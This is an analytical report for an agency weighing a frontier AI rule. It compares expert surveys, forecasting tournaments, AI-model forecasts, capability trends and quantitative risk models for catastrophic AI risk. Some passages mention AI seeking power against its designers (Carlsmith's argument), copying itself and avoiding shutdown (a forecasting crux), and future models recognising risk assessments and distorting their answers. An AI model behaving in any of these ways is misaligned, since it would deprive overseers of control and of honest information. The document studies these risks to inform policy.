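
Saeri and colleagues know the response rate for only part of their panel. They invited 826 people from a database of experts or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. The other 109 or so panelists nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

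Asking experts only about their own specialties may have raised the estimates further. Someone who studies AI-enabled weapons probably chose the subject because it seemed dangerous. As a partial check, all 272 experts, whatever their specialty, chose up to three risks that concerned them most. More of them (26.8 percent) chose weapons and cyberattacks than any other risk. That supports the category's high ranking but cannot confirm the 21 percent probability, because the experts gave no probabilities in that part of the survey.

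### What experts can and cannot know

Surveys provide good evidence of what informed people believe, but those beliefs can be wrong. AI Impacts showed that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few activists, and an agency could cite that finding if a critic called the subject fringe.

Neither study rewarded participants for accuracy. AI Impacts paid participants $50 regardless of their answers. The Delphi responses were anonymous, which made it easier to disagree with prominent colleagues but also meant that nobody's reputation depended on being right. Researchers could check some of the Delphi estimates after September 2030, but that is too late for an agency that needs a baseline before 2028.

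Experts have done reasonably well on narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different survey and found that the median forecast was mostly right for tests related to AI research. Such forecasts can be checked within a year, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes, but nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes.

The main defense of expert surveys is that no better-informed group exists. AI Impacts points out that any policy, including a decision not to regulate, is a bet on the future. It argues that the guesses of many knowledgeable people are often better than policymakers' unstated guesses. Saeri and colleagues add that generalist forecasters lack the technical knowledge to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. This defense is most convincing for questions about what AI systems will be able to do. Whether a capable system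 leads to a million deaths also depends on things like disease surveillance, hospitals and power grids, where expertise in AI is not much help.

Supporters of the Delphi method also argue that repeated rounds remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question. The rounds probably helped, but experts still interpreted the questions on the welfare of AI systems in different ways, and Saeri and colleagues left those results out of their main charts. After three rounds, the experts' typical estimates of harm clustered around the middle of the scale, but they still disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was, which is the question that matters most for the frontier rule.

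## Forecasting tournaments and standing forecast panels

The organizers of a forecasting tournament reward participants for accuracy, which the surveys of AI experts did not do. They also word each question precisely enough that an outsider could later settle it. For example, they might ask whether AI will kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period before the end of 2050, rather than whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Participants write down their reasons, read other people's arguments and revise their forecasts before the deadline.

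### Scoring a forecast

A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance to an event that happens gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Someone who gives it 20 percent gets a penalty of 0.64. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* should expect a penalty of:

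*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

Nobody can yet use this rule for a question about 2100. For its long-range questions, the Forecasting Research Institute has used reciprocal scoring. Participants give their own forecasts and also predict the other participants' forecasts, and those who predict the others best get the highest scores. The reasoning is that skilled people who think hard about a question will tend toward the right answer, so predicting their answers requires thinking hard about it too. The weakness is that if the others all make the same mistake, a participant who expects that mistake will score well.

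### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June through October 2022, and forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of highly accurate short-range forecasts. The rest were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risk in general. Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which teams worked on forecasts together and could win prizes for good written arguments.

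The table shows median forecasts of the chance that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 16 superforecasters with top reciprocal scores | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| 5 AI experts with top reciprocal scores | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |

The experts' median was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about six times for 2100. Forecasters with low estimates argued that killing so many people would be extremely hard, that millions live in remote places, and that humanity would defend itself. Those with high estimates pointed to the many ways AI could do it, including engineered pathogens and attacks on supply chains, and noted that it might need to succeed only once. Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons the greater danger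 and put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe of the same size by 2100 at 4 percent.

Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities themselves. If that skill carries over to predicting events, their forecasts deserve more weight. But superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. An agency should not rely on the last row of the table, since it represents five people.

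Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the persuasion tournament materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. People who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will learn the answer for decades.

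The experts may also have been more worried than their colleagues from the start. The organizers recruited partly through blogs and Twitter. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

### Which forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three others on AI ability, superforecasters had given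 the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

Experts did better on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, for instance, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's. This is a good reason for an agency to ignore the personal estimates of famous people, however it later combines group forecasts.

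The tournament's organizers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. They found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

The errors about AI progress still matter, because participants thought faster progress would make catastrophe more likely. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 percent. It rose to 1 percent when they assumed that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. By their own reasoning, participants who had expected slow progress should have raised their risk estimates when AI advanced quickly.

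The pattern continued after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. An agency could therefore present the 2022 superforecasts as history, but it would have trouble defending them as a current baseline.

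### Skeptics and worried experts work together

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried a more intensive form of debate, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 domain experts who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The two groups worked together to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the larger issue.

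Two groups, one worried and one skeptical, forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. Different expectations about the next few years do not explain much of it either. One of the questions most likely to narrow the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average.

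The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. This disagreement about timing is crucial for an agency whose analysis ends in 2037.

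One skeptic argued that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should bring the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. Cost-benefit arithmetic partly supports this view. If a catastrophe killed 10 percent of Americans, about 34 million people, the loss would be $340 trillion at $10 million per death. Even at the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.73 percent chance by 2050, the expected loss would be about $2.5 trillion. A rule that cost $60 million a year from 2028 through 2050 would break even, before discounting, by preventing less than a thousandth of that expected loss. The deciding official would then want to know whether a figure like 0.73 percent is meaningful, and whether the rule could prevent a disaster of that size at all.

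### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A tournament's forecasts become outdated soon after it ends, so in mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel in rounds called waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the group, which had 339 experts at launch: 119 who worked on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

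In the wave of May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe of the same scale as in the 2022 tournament. Panelists gave forecasts assuming that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers ("slow progress"), and forecasts assuming that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks ("rapid progress"). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) provides the forecasts that assume neither scenario.

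| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030 and by five for the later dates. The median expert also attributed a larger share of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario (67 percent) than in the slow one (about 30 percent).

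The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100, more than twice the panel's figures of 2 and 5 percent. The difference probably has more to do with who is on the panel than with experts becoming less worried. The panel includes many economists and policy specialists, and its members have become more impressed by AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be as important as electricity by 2040 rose from 38 to 53 percent in nine months.

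The panel considers smaller disasters far more likely. For an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70 percent, against 62 percent from experts and 35 percent from the public, so superforecasters do not dismiss every danger from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would happen if it did, and both experts and superforecasters gave a 25 percent chance that it would be by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it would be by 2035. Combined with the experts' 62 percent, this implies roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035, although multiplying medians is only approximate.

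The institute's summary of the June wave gives medians but not the number of respondents or the spread of their answers. Without the spread, an agency cannot tell how far the mean lies above the median. The panel's experts have disagreed widely on other subjects. In 2025, the top quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected 10 percent or less. An agency that wants to rely on the catastrophe forecasts should obtain the individual answers.

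Like the AI Impacts answers, these forecasts depend on the policies that participants expect. Some panelists gave low probabilities because they thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. In the 2023 collaboration, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. If the agency used such forecasts as its no-rule baseline, it would underestimate what the frontier rule could achieve.

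### The dispute over the scenarios

Even in the slow scenario, as the institute worded it in 2025, AI can do a lot by the end of 2030. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can plan and book a family vacation, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days. A moderate scenario falls between the two.

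In November 2025, the critic who publicized the 750,000-fold wording effect objected that even the slow scenario was very ambitious and that panelists could not forecast less progress than that. One of the institute's researchers replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so anyone who expected less progress could choose the slow one. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

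Events since then have mostly supported those panelists. In spring 2026, the institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. By August, language models were solving important open problems in mathematics, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. That fits poorly with the slow scenario, in which AI seldom solves difficult problems. The scenario also includes household robots, which may take longer. Still, the 0.08 percent forecast for 2030 depends on a scenario that AI progress has already partly exceeded, so an agency should treat it as a low-end case.

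A second objection led the institute to correct its report, which had said that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent. The question had asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. A forecaster might see a 60 percent chance that every panelist will choose the rapid scenario and a 40 percent chance that none will. That forecaster could reasonably answer 60 percent, the average share, or 100 percent, the most likely share. The institute now describes the results as predicted shares of the panel. An agency therefore cannot use 23 and 28 percent as weights for averaging the catastrophe forecasts.

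### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026, the institute began publishing the median catastrophe forecast of four AI models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. At launch, the median forecast of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01 percent within 12 months, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The later figures are well above the human panel's. For 2050, the individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra).

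AI models have some credibility as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points.

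There is disagreement about how to describe such results. After a wave about AI forecasting in early 2026, Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute had called superforecasters "bullish" when the institute's full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the matter. Even so, an agency would be wise to cite the full reports of the panel's waves rather than the institute's blog posts.

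These accuracy tests use ordinary questions that resolve soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it unknown how far the models' success extends to less conventional questions, such as what would happen if some other event occurred. An agency needs such conditional forecasts because it must compare the risk with and without its rule. The institute has published preliminary AI forecasts under different policy scenarios, but their accuracy is not yet known.

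A further problem for the frontier rule is that OpenAI and Anthropic, which made all four models, would both be subject to it. The models may also have learned from published human forecasts, in which case their answers would not be independent evidence.

### Calibration on events that have never happened

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. No one can check this for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because there have been no such catastrophes. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of reducing a complicated question to a made-up number. An industry lawyer challenging the frontier rule could make the same criticism.

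Waiting a few years would do little to show which group is more accurate. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 0.01 percent, while AI experts put it at 0.35 percent, 35 times as high. If no catastrophe happens by then, both groups will have excellent and almost identical Brier scores.

Even a long record of similar questions would do little to show which forecasters are more accurate. For example, one forecaster might give each of 100 independent dangers a 1 percent chance, and another might give each a 0.1 percent chance. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 37 percent chance that none occurs (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the second's imply a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰). If none occurs, the evidence favors the second forecaster by a factor of less than three, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

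Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public on the tournament's resolved questions, and defenders of forecasting argue that this kind of skill is still the best available guide. But short-run accuracy did not correlate with risk estimates, which weakens the argument for the catastrophic risks an agency most needs to estimate. Someone can be very good at forecasting energy prices or test scores and have no special insight into whether AI will kill 800 million people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

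The reply is more convincing if the agency breaks the forecast into parts. Researchers can score predictions of what AI will be able to do, and those scores show that most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Researchers can't do the same for predictions of whether a capable system will cause mass death. The panel's forecasts of smaller disasters fall between these two. If experts are right that a major AI-driven event has a 16 percent chance of happening by 2031, the absence of one by then will prove little. But the institute could ask about many kinds of lesser harm and see within a few years whether the panel tends to guess too high or too low.

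## Capability trends and quantitative risk models

An agency that wants to break its forecast into parts can start with AI systems' capabilities, because researchers measure them directly. Connecting those capabilities to harm is harder. Risk modelers try to do this by listing the events that could lead from a capability to harm and estimating how likely each is.

### What capability scores measure

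METR summarizes a model's ability as a "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization estimates how long human experts need for each of its tasks, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

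Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50 percent chance of success when *t* equals *h*. If *b* is 1, it has an 80 percent chance on tasks a quarter as long.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

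The horizons themselves are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis.

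Even so, the trend is little help for an analysis that runs to 2037. If the horizon starts at one work week and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about three months of work by January 2028, which is imaginable, but almost 3 billion years by the end of 2037. A 10 percent longer doubling time would make the 2037 figure about ten times smaller, but it would still be meaningless.

A tenfold increase in task length may not add the same difficulty at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

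A broader measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks, or standardized tests, into one scale. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 166, so a two-point difference should carry little weight. The index also has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability works like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree is the same amount of heat. An analyst therefore cannot convert a ten-point rise into a percentage increase in risk.

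High scores also come mostly from tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for employees, including the two that now lead the index.

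*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the 80 percent time horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that internal use trailed the benchmarks by about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the lag.

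### From ability to harm

Even a perfect measure of ability would leave out most of what determines harm, including who has access to the model. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that lag persists, safeguards on a company's own servers would keep a dangerous ability from determined criminals for only about half a year.

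The risk also depends on intent. Doubling a model's time horizon does not double the number of people who want to start an epidemic, although it may encourage some who had thought they could never succeed. Defenses also change, often with the help of the same models, because a system that finds software flaws for attackers can find them for defenders too. The size of the damage depends on factors such as hospital capacity and backup power, which no AI benchmark covers.

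When an attack requires several steps, the ones that AI does not make easier can greatly weaken the effect of better AI. Suppose an attack requires four steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success, so that the whole attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If AI made three of the steps certain, the chance would rise a thousandfold, but only to 10 percent, because the remaining step would be no more likely to succeed than before.

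### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to estimate the chance of reactor accidents that had never happened. One of the diagrams they used, the event tree, starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, then branches on whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the containment building holds. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of the outcome at its end.

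A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a failure requires several independent causes, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one occurs, as Shulman and Thornley did when they combined century-long risks.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both tools was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, a review group appointed by the commission concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly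 melted. But the commission kept the method, and federal regulators still use it.

A common mistake with these trees is to treat related failures as independent. If two pumps each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing independently, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a power cut with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening would stop both, the combined risk is about 11 in 10,000. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation, and the fire disabled many safety systems at once.

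### A six-step method for AI

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted these tools to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed the method on cyberattacks and believe it could also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

The analysts first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues' lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of scenarios that are plausible, resemble past attacks or show a distinct way AI could help. They then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage if the attack succeeds.

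In the third step, they estimate every value for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on historical rates and case studies. An outside specialist then reviews the results. To test this review, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

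Murray and colleagues call this third step "baseline risk", but the no-rule baseline includes AI, so the agency needs the method's later figures.

The analysts match each of those values to an indicator, usually a benchmark that the best models have not yet mastered. Controlled trials with human participants would provide more direct evidence, but they are expensive and soon out of date. The analysts pick about five tasks from the benchmark, from easy to hard. For each task, they ask experts what the value would be if that task were the hardest one the attacker's AI could reliably solve. An agency can then use a new model's benchmark result to estimate the risk.

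The experts answer using the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a relative of the Delphi method. They first estimate each value alone, giving a lowest and highest plausible figure, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their reasons as a group and estimate again, and the analysts combine the second set of estimates. Separating the range from the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

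Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws one value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the resulting loss, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. In each run, all the values come from the same expert, so someone who is pessimistic about one step stays pessimistic about the others.

### A worked example

Suppose that the agency models criminals who use AI to shut down a regional power grid for ransom. All the numbers are invented.

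| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Attempts per group per year | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |

The expected loss for the year is the product of the four factors. The middle values give nine attempts, a 2.7 percent chance of at least one success, and an expected loss of $81 million. For simplicity, this example assumes that the three values in each row are equally likely and that the rows are independent. The resulting 81 combinations can stand in for the thousands of random draws in a real simulation.

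| Expected loss per year | Combinations | Share of the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $9 million | 15 | 0.4% |
| $27 million to $243 million | 51 | 20.5% |
| $729 million to $6.6 billion | 15 | 79.1% |

Each of the four quantities is uncertain by at most a factor of three in either direction, but the highest result is 6,561 times the lowest. The average is $353 million, more than four times the middle estimate, because the few very high results raise it more than the many low ones reduce it. If the frontier rule cost $60 million a year, it would have to prevent 74 percent of the loss to break even at the middle estimate, but only 17 percent at the average.

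In the example, if criminals without AI succeeded a third as often and nothing else changed, the average loss would be $118 million, and AI would account for the other $235 million.

The average loss depends heavily on the assumption that the four quantities are independent. An AI system that makes attacks more likely to succeed may also attract more criminals and let each one attack more often. If the four quantities were always all low, all middle or all high, with equal chances, the average loss would be about $2.2 billion, six times the figure under independence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet capture the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

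They also warn that the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average values and leave out rare extremes, so the results probably underestimate risks dominated by a few enormous losses. They recommend modeling those risks separately. The likely underestimate is a serious limitation for the frontier rule because the largest disasters may account for most of the expected loss.

### Scenarios and Bayesian networks

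A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. It allows an analyst to update the whole model when new evidence arrives. Suppose an agency sees a 20 percent chance that a model would give attackers serious help. A trial would detect such help 80 percent of the time and would wrongly report it 10 percent of the time. If the trial reports serious help, the probability rises to two-thirds:

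(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%

If the trial finds none, the probability falls to about 5 percent.

Murray and colleagues use a simple network to combine the steps of each scenario. Jackson and colleagues compare that approach with an earlier proposal, also from a team led by Jackson, in which the network is the main model. That network represents the conditions that together determine whether AI-enabled cyber threats cross a threshold set by regulators, rather than following one attack in detail. It includes defenses, so an analyst can change one and see the effect on risk.

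Scenarios are easier for an expert to picture, and they show which step of an attack a safeguard would block. Networks are better at representing shared causes, such as a general improvement in AI that makes every step easier. But the number of probabilities a network needs can grow very quickly. An item with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

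The analysis of the frontier rule probably needs both kinds of model. A few detailed scenarios could show what the rule's safeguards would prevent, while a simpler network could test how much the estimate changes if AI improves faster than expected. Jackson and colleagues report that 22 experts at a workshop came closer to a similar view, expecting the field to use several models instead of one. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but still show that the same safeguard would prevent the most.

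### Unsolved problems

The workshop's participants doubted that any set of scenarios covers enough of the risk. They suggested that many current models may in effect give lower bounds, because each includes only a few of the ways harm could occur. Coverage is incomplete even for cyberattacks, which specialists have cataloged for years. Loss of control has no historical cases, and nobody has an objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough.

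Validation is just as difficult, because the catastrophes in these models have not happened. Researchers can check parts of a model, for example by comparing its predictions with trials of how much AI helps novice hackers. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the overall risk estimate. Neither check shows that the estimate is right. Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't will also get harder as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work.

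Few people understand both AI and the relevant danger well enough to supply the estimates. Workshop participants considered using superforecasters instead, but did not settle whether generalists can judge technical questions such as how much an AI model would help with one step of a cyberattack.

Murray and colleagues designed their method for the next 12 months, which is another problem for a ten-year analysis. Jackson and colleagues question whether one representative attack can describe even a single year, because attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month.

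### AI-simulated experts

To get around the shortage of experts, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists, each with a detailed background and way of working. One was a professional who tests companies' security by breaking into their systems. The researchers averaged the five answers.

The simulated experts' estimates reflected which tasks were harder and changed sensibly when the researchers made the attackers more skilled or the defenses stronger. Estimates based on two different benchmarks of similar skills differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. But the simulated experts' estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. They were also lower than people's estimates of the danger from AI that had mastered a benchmark of hacking competitions.

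Jackson and colleagues conclude that estimates from AI-simulated experts can be coherent without being accurate. They also consider it circular to ask AI how dangerous AI is, especially if future models can recognize a risk assessment and distort their answers. Officials may trust human experts more, even when AI models forecast equally well. For the frontier rule, simulated experts would be most useful for identifying the inputs that matter most, which the agency could then ask human experts to estimate.

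### Carlsmith's argument about loss of control

Most of these models start with an attacker, but loss of control may not involve one. The best-known attempt to break that risk into steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from the probabilities of six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true.

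| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| Developers have strong reasons to create and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making a version that never seeks power against its designers' wishes is much harder than making one that does so but still looks useful | 40% | 21% |
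| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Small increases in the first five probabilities, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, would double the original estimate.

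The fourth row may be more useful to an agency than the last. It implies a 14 percent chance that power-seeking AI will cause at least $1 trillion in damage by 2070, a loss much closer to those counted in a regulatory analysis. However, the damage could come from several incidents, and 2070 is 33 years after the agency's analysis ends.

Critics object that long chains of premises make the final estimate too low. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100 percent, and six steps at 80 percent each multiply to only 26 percent. They may also forget to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. At 50 percent for each, Trump's overall chance was about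 2 percent. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is much stronger than he was at the first, and Trump won the nomination.

The bias can also be upward. The AI Impacts surveys suggested that specific detail can raise an estimate, and an author who omits a necessary step, such as people failing to shut the system down in time, will overestimate the total probability.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes the earlier premises, so the inputs are what need checking. One way to check them is to combine several steps and judge the result directly. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises together imply that if advanced planning AI is affordable and developers want it, there is about a 10 percent chance that humanity permanently loses power. Anyone who finds that figure far too low or too high should revise the separate estimates, which makes them consistent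 with the combined judgment but not necessarily accurate.

### What a risk model gives an agency

A critic has little to examine in a survey answer of 5 percent. If the agency publishes a model like the power grid example, an industry lawyer can challenge the assumed number of criminal groups, and the agency can show how much the result depends on it and replace just that number when better evidence appears. The workshop's participants generally favored updating models after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on a fixed schedule.

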